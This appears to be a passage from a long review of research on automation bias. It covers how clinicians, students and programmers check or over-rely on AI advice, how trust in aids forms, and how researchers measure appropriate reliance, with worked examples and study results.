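The students missed nearly half of the unsafe prescriptions even without an aid, so they had a lot to gain from one. At these rates, alerts would reduce missed errors overall if the system flagged more than about 41 percent of unsafe prescriptions. That calculation leaves out patients who go without a medicine they need because of a false alarm. It also assumes that students would respond the same way to a system that failed more or less often.

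The system also recorded when students had the drug reference open. They spent a smaller share of their time on the reference with alerts than without them. When the alerts were wrong, less checking was associated with more errors.

In *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Task Complexity on Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2018) compared scenarios with three medicines and scenarios with eight, expecting overload to explain missed errors. The longer scenarios were more demanding, and alerts reduced the load in them. But where the alerts were wrong or absent, the students who missed the unsafe medicine had a lower load than those who caught it. They seem to have put in too little effort rather than been overloaded. However, the lower load may be a result of missing the error rather than its cause, because students who notice a dangerous prescription have to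 put effort into resolving it.

Neither longer scenarios nor an interruption with a dose calculation led to more automation bias errors. Lyell and colleagues point out that partly completed orders stayed on the screen, which made it easy to resume after interruptions. They also caution that the students had little prescribing experience and that no patient could be harmed. The experiment therefore shows that alerts can displace checking, but not how often they do so on a ward.

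### When a check is worth its cost

Checking less is sometimes sensible. An analyst who redid everything an AI agent had done would save no time by using it. A simple cost-benefit account describes when a check is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance, as the person believes it to be, that the aid's output contains an error. Let *d* be the chance that a check would find the error if it is there, *L* the loss if the error passes, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking prevents the loss with probability *p* × *d*, so it pays when

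*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Equivalently, the person should check when *p* is greater than *c*/(*dL*).

Suppose an undetected error in an agent's notebook will lead to 200 minutes of rework. A domain expert needs 10 minutes to check the notebook and finds the error 80 percent of the time. A novice needs 20 minutes and finds it 20 percent of the time. These figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

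| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding an error, *d* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cost of a check, *c* | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Checking pays if *p* is above | 6.25% | 50% |
| Average result of checking if *p* is 10% | 6 minutes gained | 16 minutes lost |

The novice has good reason to skip the check at *p* = 10%, because it is so unlikely to find anything. The novice would do better to ask an expert, or not to use the notebook for anything important. Telling novices to check more carefully would mostly waste their time unless someone also gave them a check that works.

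The expert can also go wrong because *p* is an estimate. After a long run of good notebooks, the expert may believe that only 5 percent contain an error, which is below the threshold, and stop checking. If the true figure is 10 percent, the expert loses an average of 6 minutes per notebook by not checking. The expert may not notice this loss, since most of the errors would be found only by checking.

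The decision to check also depends on who bears the loss. If the analyst expects to do only 20 of the 200 minutes of rework, with colleagues doing the rest, the expert's threshold rises from 6.25 to 62.5 percent. The check is still worth making for the company, but the analyst has little reason to make it. Participants in an experiment also have little to lose personally. Lyell's students handled errors that would have been dangerous on a ward, but *L* was close to zero for the students themselves.

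### Attention that drifts without a decision

The cost-benefit account assumes that people weigh whether to check, even if only roughly. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and based their explanation mainly on attention. On their account, people withdraw attention from a task that an aid is handling, especially when other tasks compete for it, without deciding that checking takes too much effort. As long as nothing visibly goes wrong, attention falls further. Both experts and novices showed this complacency, and simple practice did not overcome it.

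The two accounts often predict the same behaviour. Someone with many tasks has less attention to spare and also gives up more by stopping to check. A long run of correct answers makes people less attentive and also lowers *p*. Users who approve an agent's actions one at a time could stop reading the requests for either reason.

The accounts differ on cases where people have already looked at the evidence. These people have already made the effort to check, so the inequality gives no reason for them to ignore what they found. Yet Lyell and colleagues cite human-factors experiments in which some participants followed wrong advice after opening all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". A low *d* could produce the same result if the participants did not understand what they had opened, but otherwise inattention is the better explanation.

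A recent experiment with ChatGPT also suggests that attention matters. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) gave 342 Chinese undergraduates reasoning tasks and questions that required them to evaluate information. All of them first answered alone, and two of the three groups then consulted ChatGPT before giving a final answer. One of these two groups also had to reflect briefly before the final answer. Students who consulted ChatGPT without this step became more confident and accepted 62.4 percent of its wrong recommendations. Those who had to reflect accepted 39.7 percent, although the advice was about equally accurate. The reflection did not make the students more knowledgeable or the tasks more important. But it may have made them reconsider how likely ChatGPT was to be wrong, so the cost-benefit account could also explain the result.

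The prescribing experiment does not fit well with a strict version of the attentional account. Many human-factors researchers had thought that automation bias arises only when people do several tasks at once, but the students in Sydney were doing only one. It is also hard to believe that they weighed the effort of checking against its benefits, because the reference was close at hand and the instructions told them to use it. Lapses of attention and decisions to save effort probably both occur. Handing in a notebook unread looks more like a decision that reading it isn't worth the effort, while a pilot's neglect of a gauge during a busy approach looks more like a lapse of attention. The difference matters for remedies, because making a check easier helps only people who are attentive enough to do it.

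### Where experienced readers look

Eye-tracking lets researchers observe attention more directly. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of ten mammogram readers from Britain's National Health Service breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system that outlined and scored suspicious areas.

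The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was often wrong. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and flagged something in 14 of the 20 cases without cancer. Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71 percent (about ten) without AI and 39 percent (between five and six) with it.

False alarms had no such effect. Of the cases where the AI flagged something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39 percent with the AI and 21 percent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report for radiologists, describes one healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI outlined three areas. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without the AI, and two did so with it. The AI scored the three areas only 10 to 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

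The effort that checking takes can explain part of this contrast. Sánchez (2026) observes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a clinician can easily check a flagged area by looking at it. When a flag is missing, the clinician has nowhere in particular to look and can only check by searching the whole image as if the AI were not there, which is the effort the AI seems to make unnecessary.

The eye movements fit the same pattern, but the changes were small. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib and co-workers interpret this as reduced search effort. Yet a 6 percent drop seems too small to explain why readers caught almost half as many cancers. Some readers may have looked at the right place, seen something doubtful and dismissed it because the AI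 had not marked it. They would then have weighed the evidence differently rather than seen less of it.

Such weighing can be reasonable. If an AI finds nearly all cancers, its failure to flag a doubtful shadow is good evidence that the shadow is harmless. But the AI in this study was set up to miss 35 percent of the cancers, and readers who were reassured when it flagged nothing missed cancers as a result. Taib and colleagues show that experienced readers are susceptible, but the size of the fall does not carry over to a clinic where the AI misses far fewer cancers. All ten readers worked first without AI and then with it, so the order may have affected the results.

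*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study, found a benefit in the same shift of attention. With AI support, 12 radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This makes the search more efficient when the AI has marked the right areas, but cancer elsewhere is easier to miss. The higher detection rate in the Swedish MASAI trial suggests that the gains outweigh the losses in routine screening.

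### Physicians trained to expect mistakes

The mammography readers had long experience with mammograms but little experience with the AI. People who understand an aid's weaknesses might be harder to mislead. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically.

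Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

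Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers in much the same way as in the trial by Goh and colleagues. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), specified points for the reasoning as well as the final choice, so a physician who copied a wrong diagnosis could lose points on both.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
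|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% confidence interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages include three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If those three were unaffected, the loss on the cases with inserted errors would be about twice the average loss, or 28 points on the reasoning score.

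Sánchez notes that all the physicians in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether training helped. They might have done worse without it. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT. Part of the 14-point difference may come from the correct advice helping the other group, so the harm relative to a physician working alone could be smaller. Still, 20 hours of training did not make these physicians reliable at catching the errors.

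A list of diagnoses is also harder to check than an outlined area on a mammogram. With about twelve minutes per case, *c* was high, and a fluent explanation that seemed to fit the symptoms would have kept *p* low. This is an inference from the design, because the trial did not measure load or record which sources the physicians opened. In an earlier mammography experiment, wrong ratings from a simulated AI also misled very experienced radiologists, even though they had the image in front of them.

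### When a wrong label shapes the evidence

The physicians in Pakistan did not learn during the trial whether their diagnoses were right. In much real work people do see their results, which might correct misplaced reliance. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians.

The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, the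 drug did nothing, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each sensitivity group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug works:** share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| **Drug works:** rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
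| **Drug useless:** share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| **Drug useless:** rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the AI's labels influenced treatment in a way that made the labels look correct. Physicians treated 89 percent of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom about 19 would be expected to recover. They treated only 56 percent of the 30 others, of whom about 14 would be expected to recover. A physician who remembered only which group did better would conclude that the AI was right, although the difference came entirely from the physician's own decisions. Detecting the error requires comparing treated with untreated patients within each group, but on average only about three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated.

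Limited evidence is a less convincing explanation for the physicians' error in the second experiment. Recovery was equally common in both groups, and physicians left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated. About 13 of those 19 would be expected to recover anyway, but physicians still rated the useless drug at 47 for that group. Physicians who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it higher, which suggests that they counted the patients who took it and recovered, and gave too little weight to those who recovered without it. Psychologists call this an illusion of causality. In an earlier study by Vinas and colleagues, members of the public made the same mistakes.

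Attitudes did not predict who would follow the labels. In the first experiment, physicians who viewed AI favourably, or who rated this AI as reliable, did not differ detectably from other physicians in how they gave out the drug. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people decide how far to rely on an aid by how likely they think it is to be wrong. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people may hold unspoken attitudes that a questionnaire does not capture.

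Vinas and colleagues also discuss a more charitable reading. Following the labels at the start was reasonable because the disease was unfamiliar, nobody said that the AI was unproven, and physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The final ratings are harder to defend, because the physicians were judging what the drug had done for patients they had just treated. The experiments also had no group without labels, or with labels from a human colleague, so they do not show that AI is especially likely to mislead. The participants came from an online recruitment platform and had reported their own profession.

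### What workers notice about their own effort

Laboratory experiments rarely show whether people are aware of doing less. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), of Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents gave 936 examples of what they had used it for and reported, for each one, whether they had thought critically and how much effort this took compared with doing the task without AI.

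For most kinds of thinking, a majority of respondents said the work took less effort with AI. Respondents who were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Both patterns fit the checking inequality if confidence in the AI corresponds to a low *p* and confidence in oneself to a high *d*. Some respondents also gave reasons that match its other terms, such as lack of time or a belief that checking was not part of their job.

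The survey cannot establish that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People may choose AI for routine tasks that need little thought and where their confidence in it is justified. Self-confidence is also not the same as skill, and the researchers did not check anyone's work for errors. Respondents said the kind of effort changed as well as the amount. They put less effort into gathering information and producing material, and more into verifying the AI's output and fitting it into their work.

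People may also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed sixteen programmers through 246 real tasks in large software projects to which they had contributed for about five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

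These programmers still checked the AI's work. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions, and most said they read every line of code it wrote. They were domain experts with a high *d*, and they spent time writing instructions, waiting, and reviewing and correcting the results. One possible explanation for their mistaken impression is that reviewing code felt easier than writing it, and they assumed that less effort meant less time. Becker and colleagues did not measure cognitive load, so they could not test this.

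The slowdown is specific to the tools of early 2025. METR began a follow-up later that year with newer tools, and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original group now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more). For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because some programmers had declined to take part rather than do some of their work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

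## How trust in an aid forms, and how reliance is measured

People decide whether to check an aid partly by how likely they think it is to be wrong. They rarely know its error rate, so they go by what they have seen and heard of it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how this impression forms, and much of the later research starts from its account. It defines trust as the expectation that an aid will perform well when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust matters most when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully.

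Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is more trust than the system's abilities justify, and it can lead to over-reliance. In Lee and See's example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is less trust than the system's abilities justify, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

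### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust:

- **Performance** is what the aid does, including its record so far.
- **Process** is how the aid works, and whether its method suits the situation.
- **Purpose** is why the designers built it, and whether the person is using it for that.

People also infer one basis for trust from another, for example by taking a good record as a sign of a sound method. That inference fails in the notebook task, because the agent reached its high accuracy by predicting a label it had invented. A domain expert can examine the method directly, but a novice mostly has to judge the tool by its results and by what other people say about it. Lee and See add that trust tends to be fragile when it has only one basis, and can withstand unexpected events when it has several.

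Experience with automation can raise trust. In one study that Lee and See cite, pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. More trusting people can also be better at noticing when automation fails. In another experiment they cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 percent of an aid's failures, compared with 18.7 percent for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust.

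### What pushes trust off target

When an aid seldom fails, early right answers are weak evidence of how often it does. An aid that is wrong once in 20 cases has a 36 percent chance of getting its first 20 cases all right, and one that is wrong once in 100 cases has an 82 percent chance. A user who has seen 20 right answers in a row therefore cannot confidently tell which of the two they have, although one errs five times as often as the other. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) adds that people's beliefs about an aid often lag behind its true performance. Users may therefore keep their early impression of a tool after a new version has replaced it.

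Wording can affect trust even when it doesn't indicate accuracy. Lee and See cite research in which dominant people preferred a computer that gave definite instructions, while submissive people preferred one that made tentative suggestions. A language model's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones, so a reader who treats fluency as a sign of competence will trust both.

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. In it, 240 people judged whether the prices in car advertisements were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. When the advice came with a short written explanation, people followed right advice more often (74.6 percent of the time, against 69.9 percent without one), but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. The explanations contained reasons as well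 as fluent prose, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may also put high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. This agreement may add no new evidence, for example when a physician and an AI read the same X-ray.

People also respond to agreement among an aid's own assessments. The AI in the car experiment assessed each price from the photographs alone, from the technical details alone and from both together, and some participants saw all three verdicts. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right equally often whether or not the two separate ones agreed. Seeing them agree still made participants follow the advice more, while seeing them disagree made no detectable difference. Agreement is often a good sign, and participants could not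 have known that it was uninformative here, but their failure to react to disagreement is harder to explain.

Even an accurate view of an aid's average performance may be a poor guide to a particular case. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of competence, and "specificity" for whether that trust is tied to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies specificity to lawyers, who need to know an AI tool's strengths and weaknesses to decide how much to check. If a tool summarises contracts well but often cites the wrong precedents, a lawyer who trusts it moderately for everything will check the summaries too much and the precedents too little.

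### When trust and reliance come apart

Trust is only one influence on whether people rely on an aid. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about an aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the aid, and circumstances then affect whether the person acts on that intention. For example, an operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on. *Belief Updating and Delegation* describes a classic model in which people are more likely to rely on an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A novice who has little trust in an aid may therefore still follow it because they trust their own judgment even less.

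*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports such a gap in an online pilot study of 59 nurses and nine physicians. Participants read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. They were then told whether the recommendation was right.

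These ratings averaged 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones. But participants still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They accepted 84 percent of the right ones (568 of 680), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Ratings and decisions may differ because a rating can fall slightly without changing a yes-or-no decision. Choudhury and colleagues caution that the averages do not show that anyone recognised an error and accepted it anyway.

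In the pilot, the first four recommendations were right for every participant. When the first wrong one followed, 28 of the 68 participants (41 percent) accepted it. This was below the average for wrong recommendations, so the early right answers do not seem to have made participants especially credulous. However, nobody saw the cases in an order that began with errors, so there is no comparison for this result. Participants who rated one recommendation higher also tended to rate the next one higher, perhaps because they carried their impression over or because they had steady rating habits. The task was also unusual for nurses, who do not ordinarily make all such diagnoses on their own.

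Confidence can be as poor a guide as trust. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees to decide from children's records whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. Each person reviewed four cases, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. On a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident), their confidence averaged 1.31 when the suggestion was right and 1.40 when it was wrong.

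Confidence in one's own decision is different from trust in the software, and someone who spots an error is justified in being confident. The trained clinicians decided correctly in four of the six cases where the software was wrong. The trainees decided incorrectly in all four cases where they received wrong advice, with an average confidence of 1.25. When the software was right, the trainees did better, with 11 correct decisions out of 16 against nine for the trained clinicians. This fits some studies' finding that experts are reluctant to follow algorithms, but ten decisions with wrong advice are too few to establish a difference.

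Leroy and colleagues also report that they accidentally left in one child's record a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not, and only two of the six people who used it on this case decided correctly, compared with three of six without it.

General attitudes to AI predict reliance no more dependably. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people real and AI-generated faces, with guidance that was right half the time. Among those who believed the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. But in the drug experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians who viewed AI favourably did not follow its labels noticeably more than other physicians did. A questionnaire about trust therefore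 cannot replace a record of what people do, and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues for tracking both together over time.

### Four outcomes of advice

If a task has a known right answer, a person can respond to advice in four ways: follow right advice, reject right advice (under-reliance), follow wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject wrong advice. Suppose three people each decide 100 yes-or-no cases with an aid that is right in 80 of them. User A always agrees with the aid. User B follows most of the right advice and rejects most of the wrong advice. User C agrees as often as B does but picks the cases to reject almost at random.

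| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 80 | 70 | 62 |
| Right advice rejected | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| **Cases of agreement with the aid** | 100 | 78 | 78 |
| **Correct decisions** | 80 | 82 | 66 |

B and C both agree with the aid in 78 cases, but B makes 16 more correct decisions. The agreement rate does not show this difference because it counts agreement with right and wrong advice alike. C's trust looks well calibrated, since C follows the aid in 78 percent of cases and the aid is right in 80 percent. Trust that is calibrated on average is therefore not enough for appropriate reliance, which requires distinguishing the cases where the aid is right from those where it is wrong.

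Accuracy also hides the difference between A, who never catches an error, and B, who catches 12, because they score almost the same. If the aid were right on only 60 cases, A would score 60, while B would average 76.5 by following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice at the same rates as before. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a definition under which trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A would agree with any aid, so A's agreement does not depend on how good this one is.

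B's caution also causes errors, because B rejects ten pieces of correct advice. At B's rates of rejecting correct and incorrect advice, checking is more accurate than blind agreement only when the aid is right in fewer than about 83 cases in 100. With an aid that was right in 95, A would score 95 and B about 86. A company that judged its staff by accuracy alone would then have reason to prefer A, and would have nobody who noticed when the aid failed.

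*From Process to Evidence* recommends reporting two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. These are 100 and 0 percent for A, 87.5 and 60 percent for B, and 77.5 and 20 percent for C. The two rates also help explain an apparent success in the car experiment. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict decided correctly in 61.8 percent of cases, while those who also saw the separate verdicts and the explanations did so in 66.9 percent. The second group followed correct advice more often (77.4 percent against 67.8) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4 percent against 43.8), though the difference in rejecting wrong advice could be due to chance. The main change was that they agreed with the AI more often, and agreeing every time would have been correct in 75 percent of cases.

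### Did the aid change the decision?

The four outcomes still leave out what the person would have decided alone. Someone who agrees with an aid may have reached the same answer before seeing it. To find out, researchers can record a first decision before they show the advice, as the seven clinical studies did. Two common measures use the cases where person and aid at first disagree:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to the aid's right answer.
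- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which a person who was right keeps that answer against the aid's wrong one.

Suppose User B first answered all 100 cases alone and got 76 right. The aid was right in 62 of those and wrong in 14. After seeing the advice, B switched to the aid's answer in eight of the 18 cases where only the aid was right, and in two of the 14 where only B was right. Relative AI reliance is then 8/18, or 44 percent, and relative self-reliance is 12/14, or 86 percent. B already agreed with the aid in 68 cases, so the advice accounts for only ten of the 78 final agreements.

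*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) builds a larger set of measures on the same idea. Two of them divide the odds of a bad response to advice by the odds of the corresponding good one. For automation bias, the bad response is giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and the good one is keeping the right answer. B did the first twice and the second 12 times in 100 cases, which gives (2/98) ÷ (12/88), or 0.15. For self-anchoring, the bad response is sticking to a wrong answer against right advice, and the good one is switching. B did the first 10 times and the second 8 times, which gives (10/90) ÷ (8/92), or 1.28. Values well above 1 indicate a bias, so if B has one, it is self-anchoring.

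They applied the measures to four medical studies that they say included 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, though the samples they describe add up to 314 people. The data overlap with those in the earlier comparison of clinicians, AI and the two together. The influence index in the last column shows how much people's agreement with the AI rose after they saw its advice, corrected for chance.

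| Study | Final agreement with the AI | Automation bias | Self-anchoring | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 0.21 | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 79% | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Knee MRI | 71% | 0.02 | 6.94 | 0.00 |

Agreement with the AI was almost the same in the studies of spinal X-rays and knee scans, but the AI had the most influence in the spinal study and almost none in the knee study. The radiologists reading knee scans had mostly reached the AI's answer on their own, and when they had not, they seldom changed their answer.

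Less experienced participants were sometimes easier to influence. In the heart-trace study, novices who saw advice without explanations changed about a quarter of their answers, always to match the AI, while experts changed fewer than a tenth. The novices also benefited more from these changes. In the endoscopy study, which had by far the most participants, specialists and trainees hardly differed. Campagner and colleagues did not correct for their many comparisons, and they present the results mainly to demonstrate the measures.

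One of the new measures, "appropriate influence", is hard to interpret. It is meant to show how much more appropriately people relied on the AI than they would have by chance. If the person and the AI were both right from the start, the case counts in the person's favour only if the advice made them more confident, so a clinician who was already certain gets no credit. The orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays gained more accuracy from the AI than any other group, yet their score was −0.22.

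Researchers have not settled on a common set of measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used some version of the four outcomes, ten used the two relative measures, and two used an approach close to that of Campagner and colleagues. The choice of measure can change the result. If a person's first answer and the AI's answer are both wrong and the person does not change theirs, the four-outcome approach counts this as over-reliance, while the relative measures leave it out. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices as participants, so researchers know little about how well the measures work for domain experts.

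### When there is no single right answer

All these measures depend on someone deciding what the right answer was, which is already difficult in some of the experiments above. Three automotive experts had to judge what car prices were reasonable. In the autism study, participants decided whether to refer a child for evaluation, but Leroy and colleagues scored them against an expert's diagnosis. A clinician who refers a child without autism has made an error by that standard, although the referral may have been sensible.

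Open-ended work makes reliance even harder to measure. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers developed the measures mostly for tasks where a person accepts or rejects one of a few fixed answers. Text, code and analyses from generative AI often have no single correct version, and the same draft may be more useful to one user than to another. People can also accept parts of an AI's advice, reject other parts or delay acting on it, as intensive care clinicians did with treatment advice in a study that Choudhury and colleagues cite.

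Researchers could divide an agent's notebook into separate choices, some of which have a right answer. The invented label, for example, is a mistake, and researchers can count how many analysts catch it. Other choices, such as the type of model, may have several good answers, depending on how the company wants to use the predictions. A panel of experts could rate the finished work, but the rating would mix the agent's contribution with the analyst's.

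The measures also record a person's decision but not how they reached it. An analyst who weighs the alternatives and keeps the agent's choice of model gets the same score as one who never noticed there was a choice. Lyell and colleagues could observe whether medical students opened the drug reference before prescribing, but a count of accepted advice does not include this information.

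## How experts and novices respond to a single piece of advice

A common claim is that novices follow too much AI advice because they can't recognise when it is wrong, and that experts follow too little because they prefer their own judgment. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in these terms. In work it cites, professional forecasters valued an algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

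Some of the support for the claim is weak. In *Can Less Be More?* (De Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025), 11 physicians and 10 medical students used two versions of an aid to diagnose forearm fractures in children. The paper's summary reports that only the novices tended to over-rely on one version, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Larger experiments support the claim about novices better than the claim about experts. People with more expertise usually follow incorrect advice less often, although they still follow a lot of it. Whether they also reject correct advice more often varies between experiments.

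### What expertise could change

People who know the task can find an error more easily, and looking for one usually takes them less effort, as in the checking inequality. They also use advice differently. De Vries and colleagues describe a baggage-screening study in which experts seemed to use the aid to confirm their own hypotheses, while novices used it to help form one.

Experts also tend to be more confident in their own answers, which makes them slower to give those answers up, whether they are right or wrong. Non-experts who are overconfident in their skill may resist advice in the same way.

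Experts may find repeated advice more tiring than novices do, because someone who already has an opinion must reconcile the advice with it each time. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with a series of personal finance decisions. The AI's advice was always appropriate, but participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on. They accepted more of it if the AI advised on only some of the decisions, even though the researchers chose those decisions at random. Participants who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less of the advice in that case.

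Concern for professional standing could lead a specialist to reject software's advice for fear of looking replaceable, or to follow it for fear of blame if the software turns out to be right. De Vries and colleagues cite research in which systems that recommended one option and argued for it could make clinicians feel they were competing with the software and stop using it. The experiments below did not isolate this motive, so the size of its effect is unknown.

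### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In the best-known test of expertise, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category that appeared to be from an AI system. The suggestions were right for all 10 images in a training set and wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed. The group sizes below come from a press release by the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

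| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but a difference of 26 percentage points when it was wrong. This fits the claim that novices follow suggestions too much, but not the claim that experts follow them too little, since the very experienced radiologists did at least as well as the others when the suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases.

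The size of these effects is specific to the experiment. The researchers made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI, and the suggestions were wrong on 30 percent of images, an error rate few hospitals would accept. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have encouraged trust. Every image came with a suggestion, so radiologists may have made some of the same errors without one. The very experienced group had only five members.

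A smaller experiment found that wrong advice did not sway very experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without seeing the AI's marks and 7 times with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The two experiments' results may differ because a marked spot is easier to dismiss than a suggested category on a graded scale, but with so few readers, the difference could also be due to chance.

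The pattern also holds for advice from language models. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports research by MIT and others in which non-experts tended to trust a model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to recognise the mistakes.

### Distrusting an AI and following it anyway

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment, even with evidence that the algorithm would do better. It may cause under-reliance, but people may also reject correct advice because they are sure of their own answer and would reject the same advice from anyone. Researchers can separate these two causes by giving people the same advice labelled as coming from different sources.

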